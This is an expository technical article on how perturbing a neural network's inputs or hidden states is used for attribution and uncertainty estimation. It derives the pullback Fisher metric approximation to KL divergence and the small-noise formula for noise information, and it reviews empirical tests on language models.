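# Faithfulness of perturbation-based attributions and uncertainty measures in neural networks

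## Hidden states, output distributions and what counts as a faithful explanation

Perturbation methods involve changing a neural network's input or one of its internal states and recording how the output changes. For example, a researcher might cover part of a photograph and measure how much an image classifier's confidence falls, or add random noise to the activations in a middle layer of a language model and measure how much its next-word predictions vary. Much of the appeal of these methods is that they don't require a theory of how the network works.

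Some researchers use the responses to explain the network's output. If hiding a region of the photograph changes the output, that region presumably mattered. Others use the responses to measure uncertainty. If a slight disturbance changes the output, the prediction is unstable and perhaps nobody should rely on it. Both conclusions are about the network as it normally runs, but the evidence comes from the network when it is disturbed.

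### From input to output distribution

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers (a vector), combines them using constants learned in training, and passes on the resulting vector. The vector at a chosen layer and position is a *hidden state*, usually written $h$.

A language model's input is text split into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) divides the computation that follows into three phases. First, an embedding turns each token into a vector. Next, a stack of blocks revises these vectors. Each block takes the current hidden state and the states at earlier positions in the text, computes an update and adds it to the current state, so the hidden state accumulates the updates from all earlier blocks. Finally, the model normalises the final hidden state and multiplies it by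 the unembedding matrix to get one raw score, called a *logit*, for each token in its vocabulary. An image classifier ends similarly, with one logit per class.

Logits can be any real numbers, so they are not yet probabilities. The *softmax* function converts them by exponentiating each logit $z_i$ and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The result is the *output distribution*, a set of positive numbers that sum to one. Suppose a classifier with three classes produces the logits 1.95, 0.69 and 0. Their exponentials are roughly 7, 2 and 1, which sum to 10, so the output distribution is $p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$.

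Some changes inside the network do not affect the output. Adding 5 to all three logits leaves $p$ unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Liang and colleagues point out that the normalisation step, one stage earlier, discards the length of the vector, so doubling the final hidden state does not change the prediction either. A perturbation can thus be very large when measured in the hidden state without changing the output, and its direction matters at least as much as its size.

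A language model generates text by choosing a token from this distribution, appending it to the text and running again. Each token in an answer therefore has its own output distribution, and a perturbation at one step can alter every later one.

### How far the distribution moves, and how spread out it is

Two quantities summarise what a perturbation does to the output. The *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. If $p$ is the output before the perturbation and $q$ the output after it, then

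$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping $p$ and $q$ generally changes its value, so it isn't a distance in the strict sense.

*Predictive entropy* takes a single distribution and measures its spread:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum when every class is equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*. The three-class example has an entropy of about 0.80 nats, against a maximum of $\log 3$, or about 1.10. The same formula works for a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, and *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer et al., 2026) uses it at every step of a model's written-out reasoning.

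The KL divergence between the original and perturbed outputs can be large when the entropy doesn't change, and small when it does. If a perturbation changes the output distribution from $(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ to $(0.2, 0.7, 0.1)$, the predicted class changes and the KL divergence is 0.63 nats, but the entropy stays at 0.80 nats because the same three probabilities are only reordered. If it instead changes the distribution to $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$, the predicted class stays the same and the KL divergence is only about 0.03 nats, but the entropy rises to 0.90 nats. A study that finds little change in the output distribution therefore hasn't shown that the uncertainty barely changed, and the reverse is also true.

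Low entropy also does not mean that the prediction is right. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, show two photographs that an image classifier got wrong, with 83% of its probability on "typewriter keyboard" for one and 88% on "stone wall" for the other. In language models, entropy also depends on wording. A model that splits its probability between "10 cents" and "$0.10" has a spread-out token distribution even though both wordings give the same answer. Liang and colleagues also give the opposite case, a mathematics question on which the sampled answers agreed but were wrong.

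### Kinds of perturbation

Perturbations come in four kinds, and each kind works on inputs as well as on hidden states.

| | In the input | In a hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Random speckle on every pixel | A random vector added to $h$ |
| Directed step | A faint shift of all pixels in the direction that most favours another class | Adding the difference between the average hidden states of two classes |
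| Removal | A grey square over part of the image, or a deleted word | Setting some activations to zero |
| Replacement | One word swapped for another | Inserting the hidden state from a run on a different text (*activation patching*) |

The last two rows differ less than they appear to, because removing a feature means replacing it with something else. A network that expects a fixed grid of pixels can't take an input with some pixels missing, so the experimenter has to fill them with substitute values, called the *baseline*. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the usual choices: all zeros, the average over the data, a sample from the training set, or a blurred version of the original. Different baselines can give different answers about the same feature.

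Perturbation sizes also vary widely. Some experiments shift a hidden state by a small fraction of its length, while *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) cites published work that multiplied internal feature values by as much as fifteen.

### One response, two readings

Hüllermeier and Waegeman reproduce an example from earlier work in which a trained classifier correctly labelled a film review negative. The review complains about "this sorry movie" and says that it stinks to heaven. Changing "this" to "that" flipped the label to positive.

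The flip can be read in two ways. It may show that the word "this" contributed a surprising share of the verdict. That is an *attribution*, a set of scores for how much each input feature or internal component contributed to an output. Or it may show that the verdict was fragile, which is a statement about uncertainty and doesn't identify a cause. The flip alone doesn't settle which description is better. The classifier might rely on the word across many reviews, or this review might sit so close to a boundary that almost any edit would have changed the verdict. The example is also adversarial, meaning that someone searched for an edit that would cause an error, so it is weak evidence about how the classifier responds to ordinary edits.

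An *uncertainty attribution* scores input features for their contribution to the model's uncertainty, whereas an ordinary attribution scores their contribution to its prediction. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu et al., 2026) gives the example of a diagnostic system that shows doctors which patterns in a patient's data caused its uncertainty.

Uncertainty can be *aleatoric*, meaning it comes from randomness or ambiguity in the data, or *epistemic*, meaning it comes from what the model has not learned. More data could reduce epistemic uncertainty but would not remove aleatoric uncertainty. The standard example is from Hüllermeier and Waegeman. Someone predicting a fair coin flip can't do better than even odds, however many flips they have seen. Someone who speaks no Swahili also has even odds of guessing whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but they could look it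 up in a dictionary.

A model that gives each answer a probability of one half has a predictive entropy of 0.69 nats in both cases. The output distribution alone can't separate them. The usual remedy is to consider many versions of the model that are all plausible given the training data, and to compare their predictions. If every version gives even odds, the uncertainty is aleatoric. If half of them are sure of "head" and the other half are sure of "tail", the average prediction is still even odds, but the spread comes from disagreement between versions, and disagreement of that sort is the standard measure of epistemic uncertainty. In symbols, with $\theta$ for the model's parameters,

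$$H[y \mid x] = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[y \mid x, \theta]\big] + I[y; \theta \mid x]$$

Total uncertainty about the output $y$ for an input $x$ is the sum of an aleatoric and an epistemic part. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual versions' predictions. The epistemic part is the *mutual information* between output and parameters, which is how much one would learn about the output by knowing the right version. Noise perturbations are attractive partly because they imitate those many versions with little computation.

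The textbook definition is incomplete, however, because whether more data reduces epistemic uncertainty depends on where the data comes from. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which all the training examples come from a region where coin flips decide the labels, but the question concerns a second region, where a single unknown bit decides the label. By the formula above, all the uncertainty about the question is epistemic. A million more examples from the first region would not reduce it, but one example from the second would eliminate it. Both definitions still work if "could reduce" is taken to mean "could reduce, given the right data".

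### Faithful and plausible explanations

Attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Conflicting explanations can't all describe the network accurately, and the one that looks most sensible may well be wrong.

The vocabulary for this problem comes largely from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Jacovi and Goldberg traced the term "faithful" explanation back to 1985 and argued that researchers repeatedly conflated two properties. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects what the model computes. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. For example, a separate text generator trained on human-written explanations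 and attached to a classifier will produce fluent reasons, with no guarantee that they reflect how the classifier works.

Jacovi and Goldberg also reject two ways of testing faithfulness with people. The first is to ask people whether an explanation looks right. Human judges don't know how the network reached its output, and "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary". The second is to check whether explanations help people do their jobs. Suppose a system highlights random content words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights don't show which words the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in a courtroom, where a judge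 might mistake it for the real explanation of a reoffending prediction.

Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. Measuring the degree is harder, and many of the proposed formal criteria themselves rely on perturbation. Researchers delete the features with the highest scores and see whether the output changes.

Schiller and colleagues define the faithfulness of an uncertainty attribution as how well it reflects the model's mechanism for estimating its uncertainty. By that standard, an explanation can be perfectly faithful to a poor estimate. It can correctly identify which pixels raised the uncertainty score even if the score has little to do with where the model makes errors.

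### From the perturbed state to the unperturbed one

The great strength of a perturbation experiment is that its immediate result is true. The experimenter put the network in a certain state, and the network produced a certain output. It is less certain that "the output changed when we removed this" means "the network was using this". That inference needs a justification for drawing conclusions about the unperturbed state from the perturbed one.

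Grant and colleagues argue that experiments that intervene on hidden states assume the resulting states are realistic for the network, and that few people check this. They build a tiny network to show what can go wrong. It sorts inputs into classes A and B, and adding the average difference between the two classes to a class-B hidden state flips the decision to A, as intended. But for one of the two class-B inputs, the flip comes entirely from a unit that is inactive on every natural input, so the intervention works through a route that the network doesn't use on natural inputs.

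If adding noise to a hidden state scatters the predictions, the network is sensitive to that noise. Interpreting this sensitivity as uncertainty, in the sense that the network has not learned enough about the input, requires a further argument, because sensitivity also depends on how much noise the experimenter added and where.

The response to a very small perturbation shows the slope of the network's function at the unperturbed state, but not what would happen if a feature were absent. Large perturbations test absence more directly, but they can put the network in states that its training never covered. Grant and colleagues stress that how much this matters depends on the claim. An engineer who only wants to steer a model's behaviour, and who will apply the same perturbation in use, needs to know little beyond how the perturbed network behaves. Someone who claims to explain how the model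 reaches its answer needs a reason to think that the perturbed network works the same way as the ordinary one.

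## How far a small change to a hidden state moves the output distribution

If a perturbation is small enough, a researcher can work out how far it will move the output distribution without running the perturbed network. The slopes of the network at the unperturbed hidden state are sufficient. Let $d$ be the change to the hidden state $h$, and let $p$ and $q$ be the output distributions before and after it. Then

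$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top G\, d, \qquad G = J^\top F J$$

Each entry of the *Jacobian* matrix $J$ is the rate at which one logit changes as one coordinate of $h$ increases. The matrix $F = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$ is the Fisher information of a softmax distribution and depends only on the output distribution. Multiplying $F$ by $J$ on both sides "pulls it back" from the logits to the hidden state, so $G$ is called the *pullback Fisher metric*.

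### Deriving the formula

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, give a full proof, and the main steps are short. Write $A(z) = \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$ for the logarithm of the softmax denominator, so that $\log p_i = z_i - A(z)$. If the perturbation changes the logits from $z$ to $z + u$, then $\log (p_i/q_i) = A(z+u) - A(z) - u_i$. Averaging this over the classes, with weights $p_i$, gives the KL divergence exactly:

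$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = A(z+u) - A(z) - \sum_i p_i u_i$$

Next, expand $A$ around $z$. Its first derivative with respect to $z_i$ is $p_i$. Its second derivatives are $p_i(1-p_i)$ when both are with respect to the same logit and $-p_i p_j$ when they are with respect to two different ones, and these are the entries of $F$. So

$$A(z+u) = A(z) + \sum_i p_i u_i + \tfrac{1}{2} u^\top F u + \text{third-order terms}$$

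When this goes into the exact expression, the linear terms cancel and $\tfrac{1}{2} u^\top F u$ is left.

The last step replaces the logit change $u$ with $Jd$. The layers above $h$ are not linear, so this introduces an error of order $\|d\|^2$ in $u$. The divergence has no term linear in $u$, so this error affects the divergence only at third order in $d$.

The quadratic term, $u^\top F u = \sum_i p_i u_i^2 - \left(\sum_i p_i u_i\right)^2$, is the variance of the logit changes, with each class weighted by its current probability. The output distribution changes only if the perturbation changes the logits by unequal amounts, and it changes mainly when the unequal changes fall on classes that already have substantial probability.

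If the hidden state in the three-class example with $p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ is the vector of logits, then $J$ is the identity. Raising the first logit by 0.3 gives a variance of $0.3^2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.0189$ and a predicted divergence of about 0.0095 nats, compared with an exact value of 0.0091. Raising it by 3 gives a prediction of 0.945 nats, compared with an exact value of 0.564. Raising all three logits by the same amount, however large, gives a predicted and exact divergence of zero.

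### Why the loss on a fixed label behaves differently

Many experiments record the change in the loss on a fixed label $y$, usually $-\log p_y$, instead of the KL divergence. Unlike the divergence, this loss has a first-order term. Its derivative with respect to each logit is $p_y - 1$ for the labelled class and $p_i$ for every other class $i$, and these are all zero only if the model gives the label a probability of one.

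If the label in the example is the first class, raising that class's logit by 0.3 lowers the loss by 0.081 nats. The linear term contributes $-0.090$ and the quadratic term $+0.009$. If the label is one of the other two classes, the same perturbation raises the loss by 0.219 nats.

The KL divergence is the average of these changes over the possible labels, weighted by the model's original probabilities: $0.7 \times (-0.081) + 0.3 \times 0.219 \approx 0.009$. To first order the gains and losses cancel exactly, and the KL divergence is what remains. (There is also a quicker argument. The divergence is zero at $d = 0$ and never negative, so $d = 0$ is a minimum and the slope there must be zero.)

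Halving a small perturbation halves the change in loss but divides the KL divergence by four. Reversing the perturbation flips the sign of the linear term in the loss but leaves the quadratic approximation to the divergence unchanged. $G$ therefore measures how far a perturbation moves the prediction, but not whether it moves towards the right answer.

Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, added random perturbations of several sizes to hidden states in open language models with roughly 1 to 9 billion parameters. They ran the remaining layers and compared the true changes with those predicted by the linear and quadratic terms. For the loss on the actual next token, the linear term alone did about as well as both terms together, and the quadratic term alone did much worse. For the KL divergence from the unperturbed output,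 the quadratic term predicted well at moderate perturbation sizes, but at the smallest sizes the divergence was too small to measure reliably.

### Null directions and effective rank

A direction $d$ is *null* if $d^\top G d = 0$, which happens when a step along $d$ changes every logit by the same amount (possibly zero) to first order. An image classifier with ten classes has only nine independent differences between logits, so a 512-dimensional hidden state has at least 503 independent null directions.

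That count applies to a whole prompt, but it doesn't help with a single hidden state in a language model, because the vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state's width. *Prompt Geometry* (Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues, 2026) treats the embeddings of all the tokens in a user's message as one long input vector. Any effect on the next token has to pass through the final hidden state, so the number of independent non-null directions can't exceed that state's width. For a ten-token message to GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with hidden states of width 768, at least 6,912 of the 7,680 input directions are null.

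A direction is null at a point if the output distribution has zero slope along it there. Cavanagh and colleagues caution that such a direction may not stay null along a finite path. Changing only the length of the final hidden state is an exception, because normalisation discards the length. In a middle layer, a change of length is generally not null, because the next block adds its update to the unnormalised state, which carries the change forward to later layers.

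In language models the near-null directions matter more. A step of length $r$ along an eigenvector of $G$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ produces a divergence of about $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda r^2$, so the eigenvalues rank directions by their effect. The *effective rank* estimates how many directions have a substantial effect. One version, the *participation ratio*, is $(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2 / \sum_i \lambda_i^2$, which equals $k$ if $k$ eigenvalues are equal and the others are zero. In the three-class example the eigenvalues are 0.33, 0.13 and 0, so the rank is 2 and the participation ratio is about 1.7. Another version scales the eigenvalues to sum to one and exponentiates their entropy.

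Using the entropy version, Wang and colleagues computed the effective rank of $G$ in GPT-2 small at 100 contexts per layer. The medians, out of a possible 768, were:

| Layer (of 12) | Median effective rank | Share of the width |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 2.4% |
| 6 | 29 | 3.7% |
| 9 | 117 | 15.2% |
| 11 | 131 | 17.1% |

The reported effective ranks for Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B are only 3 to 6 out of 4,096. These figures deserve less weight because the calculation kept only the 50 leading directions, so it could not have returned a rank above 50, and the later layers of GPT-2 small have ranks well above that. Also, in the contexts used, three tokens held at least 70% of the probability. When the output is that concentrated, few logit differences matter, so ordinary text may well give higher ranks.

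Mudarisov and colleagues compared perturbations of equal length in the leading eigendirections of $G$ and in the directions perpendicular to them. The leading directions moved the output by orders of magnitude more at almost every layer. Part of this difference is expected, because they used $G$ to choose the directions. But they measured it by taking finite steps through the real network, where strong curvature could have erased it. They too found that effective rank grew with depth and stayed far below the width of the hidden state.

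### The average effect of random noise

Suppose the perturbation is isotropic noise, with an independent random amount of mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ added to each coordinate. The cross terms in $d^\top G d$ average to zero, and the expected divergence is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2 \, \mathrm{tr}(G)$$

where the trace, $\mathrm{tr}(G)$, is the sum of the diagonal entries of $G$ and also the sum of its eigenvalues. In the three-class example the trace is $0.21 + 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.46$, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 on each logit moves the output by about 0.021 nats on average.

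The same identity can be used to estimate the trace without building $G$, which would have almost 17 million entries for a hidden state of width 4,096. Mudarisov and colleagues draw random vectors $\xi$ whose entries are $+1$ or $-1$ and average $\xi^\top G \xi$. Each product $G\xi$ takes one pass that carries the change forward to the logits, a multiplication by $F$, and one pass back.

A network can be stable on average under random noise and still be very sensitive to a chosen perturbation. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random vector has only a small component along any one eigenvector, so most of its length lies in directions that hardly affect the output. Wang and colleagues' figures for layer 3 of GPT-2 small imply a participation ratio of about 6 out of 768, so a step along the most sensitive direction moves the output at least a hundred times as far, in KL divergence,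 as an average random step of the same length. The trace also does not show whether the noisy predictions have higher entropy or are merely different.

### Euclidean length is not a neutral measure of size

The comparisons above are between perturbations of the same Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squared coordinates). Most experiments set the size of a perturbation this way, but the choice of Euclidean length doesn't follow from the network's behaviour.

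If we double the first coordinate of a hidden state and halve every weight that the next layer applies to it, the network gives the same output for every input, but a perturbation of length 1 along that coordinate now has length 2. More generally, we can replace $h$ with $Ah$ for any invertible matrix $A$, provided the next computation first applies $A^{-1}$. The perturbation $d$ becomes $Ad$ and the metric $G$ becomes $A^{-\top} G A^{-1}$, so the predicted divergence $\tfrac{1}{2} d^\top G d$ stays the same. The perturbation's Euclidean length generally changes, and noise that was isotropic in the old coordinates generally isn't in the new ones.

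Effective rank depends on the coordinates too. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) notes that a change of coordinates preserves the rank of $G$ but not its eigenvalues. Exactly null directions stay null, but a different choice of units can make a near-null direction look sensitive per unit of length. Wang and colleagues found that, at every layer they tested in GPT-2 small, even the closest multiple of the identity matrix differs from $G$ by about 98% or more of $G$'s size. They conclude that the space of hidden states is not Euclidean. A more exact conclusion would be that $G$ is very uneven in the coordinates that training happened to produce. That still matters in practice, because people add noise and steering vectors in those coordinates.

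Picozzi also shows how this can distort a comparison between models. He applied random invertible maps to the middle-layer states of several language models, leaving their behaviour unchanged, and measured how well the models agreed about which texts are close together. When the maps stretched some directions a thousand times more than others, agreement based on the angles between hidden states fell by 28%, while agreement based on output distributions stayed constant to machine precision.

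The Fisher metric is the natural choice for measuring changes in the output distribution. Chentsov's theorem shows that it is, up to an overall scale, the only metric unaffected by transformations that preserve statistical information, such as splitting one outcome into two in fixed proportions. Hidden states have no such natural metric. Using $G$ itself to set the size of perturbations would give all perturbations of equal size the same predicted effect, which doesn't help when the goal is to measure that effect. Another option is to compare a perturbation $d$ with the natural variation of the hidden state, using $d^\top \Sigma^{-1} d$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of hidden states over a sample of ordinary inputs. This quantity does not change under any linear change of coordinates, but it depends on which inputs are in the sample.

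### Tests on trained networks

Picozzi tested the formula most directly. He perturbed hidden states a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through 11 language models from six families, with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. For each of 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, he computed the predicted divergence, $\tfrac{1}{2} d^\top G d$, before the intervention, with no fitted scale, and then measured the actual divergence. The ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

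The formula is a theorem, so a failure at small steps would have pointed to a numerical error. The test shows that real models have a usable range of step sizes, large enough to measure and small enough for the quadratic term to dominate. Because Picozzi chose small steps, the test doesn't show how far that range extends.

In a second experiment, Picozzi used perturbations whose size he did not choose. A *sparse autoencoder* is an auxiliary network that approximates a hidden state as a sum of a few active features from a large dictionary. In Pythia-410M, a 410-million-parameter model, he removed one active feature at a time, 303 times in all, and measured the divergence. The measured divergence had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the prediction from $G$ and 0.896 with how strongly the feature was active. A rank correlation shows only that the predictions put the removals in nearly the right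 order, though that is often enough for attribution.

Wang and colleagues used $G$ to choose perturbations that would make a model favour, for example, "runs" over "run" while disturbing the probabilities of unrelated tokens as little as possible. If $g$ is the direction in which the preference for "runs" rises fastest per unit of Euclidean length, the quadratic formula implies that the least disruptive step lies along $G^{-1}g$ rather than along $g$. In practice they add a small multiple of the identity to $G$ so that it has an inverse, which makes the direction depend partly on Euclidean length. They compared this direction with $g$ for three verb endings, after using each to bring the model to the same preference. In the median case, stepping along $g$ disturbed unrelated tokens 1.30 times as much as stepping along the $G$-based direction in GPT-2 small. At early and middle layers, the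 ratio was 1.79 in Llama-3-8B and 2.45 in Qwen3-8B. At the deepest layers tested in these two larger models, the difference was not significant. The comparison covers only cases in which both methods reached the target, and in Qwen3-8B the step along $g$ reached no more than 36% of its targets at any layer.

Picozzi ran a similar comparison on his 11 models and used $G$ to predict the size of the advantage beforehand. At three increasing step sizes, the measured advantage averaged 92%, 86% and 76% of the prediction. The formula still identified the better direction, but it overestimated the advantage more as the steps grew.

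Replacing a word is a much larger change than any of these. Cavanagh and colleagues wrote 200 messages to a fictional bank's chatbot, made 50 versions of each by changing a single token, and tested whether distances between the input embeddings predicted the divergence between the outputs. In Qwen3-0.6B, a small chat model, the rank correlation within a message and its variants averaged 0.21 for Euclidean distance and 0.84 for a distance that adds up lengths along the straight line from one prompt to the other, recomputing the pullback metric at points along it. They also pulled back other measures of output change, such as the angle between probability vectors, and the Fisher version was the strongest in all but one comparison.

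The figure of 0.84 is for a distance that adds up lengths along a path, so it does not test the quadratic formula at a single point. This distance measures how far the output moves along the path, so one would expect it to track the distance between the endpoints unless the output takes an indirect route. Computing it also requires evaluating the network at the edited prompt, and one could then measure the divergence directly. The result is better evidence against Euclidean distance than evidence that the effect of an edit can be forecast from the original prompt alone.

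### How small is small enough

The derivation assumes that the map from hidden state to logits is smooth near $h$. Mudarisov and colleagues require the transformers they study to have smooth activation functions and normalisation steps that don't divide by a number close to zero. Many image classifiers use the ReLU activation function, which outputs zero for negative inputs and has a kink at zero. The formula holds for these classifiers as long as the perturbation doesn't push any unit's input across the kink.

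The perturbation also has to be small enough for the third-order terms to be negligible. Wang and colleagues derive a radius within which this is guaranteed. If the third-order error is at most $C\|d\|^3$ and the smallest eigenvalue of $G$ among the directions considered is $m$, the error is at most a fraction $\eta$ of the quadratic term whenever

$$\|d\| \le \frac{\eta\, m}{2C}$$

The radius shrinks as $m$ does, so the least sensitive direction determines it. Along a near-null direction, the quadratic term is tiny, and the effect of even slight curvature can exceed it.

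The formula can identify the right direction even when a step is far too large for it to guarantee the size of the divergence. In a synthetic model where Wang and colleagues could compute everything exactly, typical steps were 82 to 1,183 times longer than the guaranteed radius, depending on the model's size. The direction they chose using $G$ was still almost identical to the true best direction, with a median cosine similarity of at least 0.997.

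Picozzi separates the third-order error into two parts. One comes from the softmax and depends on how skewed the logit changes are across classes. The three-class example has only this part, which accounts for nearly all of the gap between 0.0095 and 0.0091 nats. Reversing the perturbation flips its sign, so lowering the first logit by 0.3 instead gives 0.0098 nats. The other part comes from the curvature of the layers above the hidden state. In a check on four prompts in Pythia-410M, including the curvature cut the average error in the estimated third-order term by about 95%. The formula can therefore fail at smaller perturbations in an early or middle layer than at the logits. Over larger distances, the response can take quite different shapes, including long flat stretches.

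Steps can also be too small, because the divergence shrinks with the square of the step and soon falls below the rounding error of the number formats that language models normally use. $G$ itself is sensitive to numerical precision. When Picozzi computed steering directions in the 16-bit format bfloat16 and again in 32-bit arithmetic, the absolute cosine similarity between the two versions ranged from 0.06 to 0.54 across two contexts in each of two models.

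## How noise in a hidden state changes predictive entropy

Adding random noise to a hidden state turns one output distribution into many, one for each draw of the noise. Researchers summarise these distributions in several ways and call most of the summaries "uncertainty". *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) cites three papers that used *dropout*, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero, to detect manipulated images. One scored an image by the average entropy of the noisy predictions, another by a mutual information, and the third by the variance of the predicted probabilities. The same noise can raise one of these scores and lower another.

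### Four quantities

Let $p$ be the clean prediction (the output distribution without noise), $p_\varepsilon$ the prediction after adding noise $\varepsilon$ to the hidden state, and $\bar p$ the average of $p_\varepsilon$ over all draws of the noise.

In the three-class example $p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$, suppose a coin flip decides whether the first logit goes up or down by 1. The prediction becomes $(0.864, 0.091, 0.045)$ if it goes up, with an entropy of 0.485 nats, and $(0.462, 0.359, 0.179)$ if it goes down, with an entropy of 1.033 nats. The average of the two predictions is $(0.663, 0.225, 0.112)$.

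| Quantity | Formula | Value in the example (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the clean prediction | $H(p)$ | 0.802 |
| Average entropy of the noisy predictions | $\mathbb{E}[H(p_\varepsilon)]$ | 0.759 |
| Entropy of the averaged prediction | $H(\bar p)$ | 0.854 |
| Noise information | $H(\bar p) - \mathbb{E}[H(p_\varepsilon)]$ | 0.095 |

The entropy of the averaged prediction measures uncertainty about the output when the noise value is unknown. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual noisy runs gives the *noise information*. This is the mutual information between the noise and the output, or how much one would learn about the output, on average, from being told the noise value.

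In this example, the average entropy of the noisy predictions is lower than the clean entropy, but the entropy of their average is higher. Researchers who use different measures could therefore disagree about whether the noise made the model more or less certain, even if their calculations are correct.

### Where the decomposition comes from

The subtraction in the last row comes from *active learning*, in which a learner chooses which examples to have labeled. In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011), Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues wanted to choose the example whose label would reveal the most about the model's parameters $\theta$. *Black-Box Batch Active Learning for Regression* (2023) traces this criterion to Lindley's 1956 work on the information expected from an experiment.

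The direct way to apply the criterion is to calculate how much each possible label would reduce the entropy of the parameters. This is usually impractical because there may be very many parameters, or infinitely many in the models that Houlsby and colleagues studied, and the learner would have to update its beliefs separately for every candidate example and every label it might receive. Because mutual information is symmetric, they could instead calculate how much knowing the parameters would reduce the entropy of the label on average. This equals the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions.

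Computing this difference requires only the entropies of output distributions. Houlsby and colleagues named their method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD) because it favours examples on which individual parameter settings make confident but conflicting predictions. The difference is also the epistemic part of total uncertainty. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) credits Houlsby and colleagues with dividing total uncertainty this way and notes that this division has remained popular since.

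Houlsby and colleagues also explain why the average entropy has to be subtracted. An older method, maximum entropy sampling, used only the entropy of the averaged prediction. That works for regression when every measurement is equally noisy, because the average entropy is then the same for every example. In classification it can perform badly, because the learner keeps selecting examples close to the decision boundary or in regions where the labels are largely random, and it learns little from their labels.

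Noise information has the same form, with random noise $\varepsilon$ in place of random parameters $\theta$, so the same algebra applies. However, the experimenter chooses the noise, while the distribution over parameters depends on the training data.

The algebra also shows why noise information is never negative. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) expands the two entropies in the BALD formula and combines them into the expected logarithm of a ratio, with the prediction for one setting of the parameters over the averaged prediction. With noise instead of parameters, this is

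$$I(\varepsilon; y) = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\varepsilon \,\|\, \bar p)\big]$$

Noise information is an average of KL divergences, so it can't be negative. It also can't exceed the entropy of the averaged prediction. Smith and Gal point out that a manipulated image with a confident averaged prediction must also have low mutual information, so it can escape a detector based on either entropy or mutual information.

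### Noise information when the noise is small

For small noise, the average divergence has a simple approximation. First, measure the divergences from the clean prediction instead of the averaged one. The two are related exactly by

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\varepsilon \,\|\, \bar p)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\varepsilon \,\|\, p)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p \,\|\, p)$$

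Suppose the noise has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate, independently. The averaged prediction then differs from the clean one by an amount proportional to $\sigma^2$. Divergence grows with the square of such a difference, so the last term is of order $\sigma^4$ and we can drop it. The other term is the expected divergence under random noise, which the trace of the pullback Fisher metric $G$ already gives. (Swapping the two arguments of the divergence affects only higher-order terms.) Therefore

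$$I(\varepsilon; y) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(G)$$

To leading order, noise information equals the expected KL divergence between the clean and noisy predictions. An estimate of the trace of $G$ therefore gives the noise information for every sufficiently small noise level, without running the network with noise.

In *Information capacity in the weak-signal approximation*, Kostal (2010) derived the same formula for a weak signal passing through a noisy channel, partly with biological neurons in mind. To apply his result here, we treat the injected noise as the signal and the random draw of a class from the output distribution as the channel's noise. For injected noise with any covariance matrix $C$, his formula gives $\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{tr}(GC)$. It depends on the injected noise only through $C$, so Gaussian noise and a coin flip between two values carry the same information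 to leading order if their covariances match.

The approximation fails when the noise is large, because it grows without limit while noise information can't exceed the logarithm of the number of classes. In the three-class example, independent noise with a standard deviation of 3 on each logit gives a predicted noise information of 2.07 nats, which is above the maximum possible value of 1.10 nats.

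Sampling introduces another error. Experimenters usually average the predictions from $K$ noisy runs, and this average lies closer to the sampled predictions than the true average does. The estimate of noise information is therefore too low, and for small noise it averages $(K-1)/K$ times the true value. Ten runs give about 90% of the true value on average, and a single run always gives zero.

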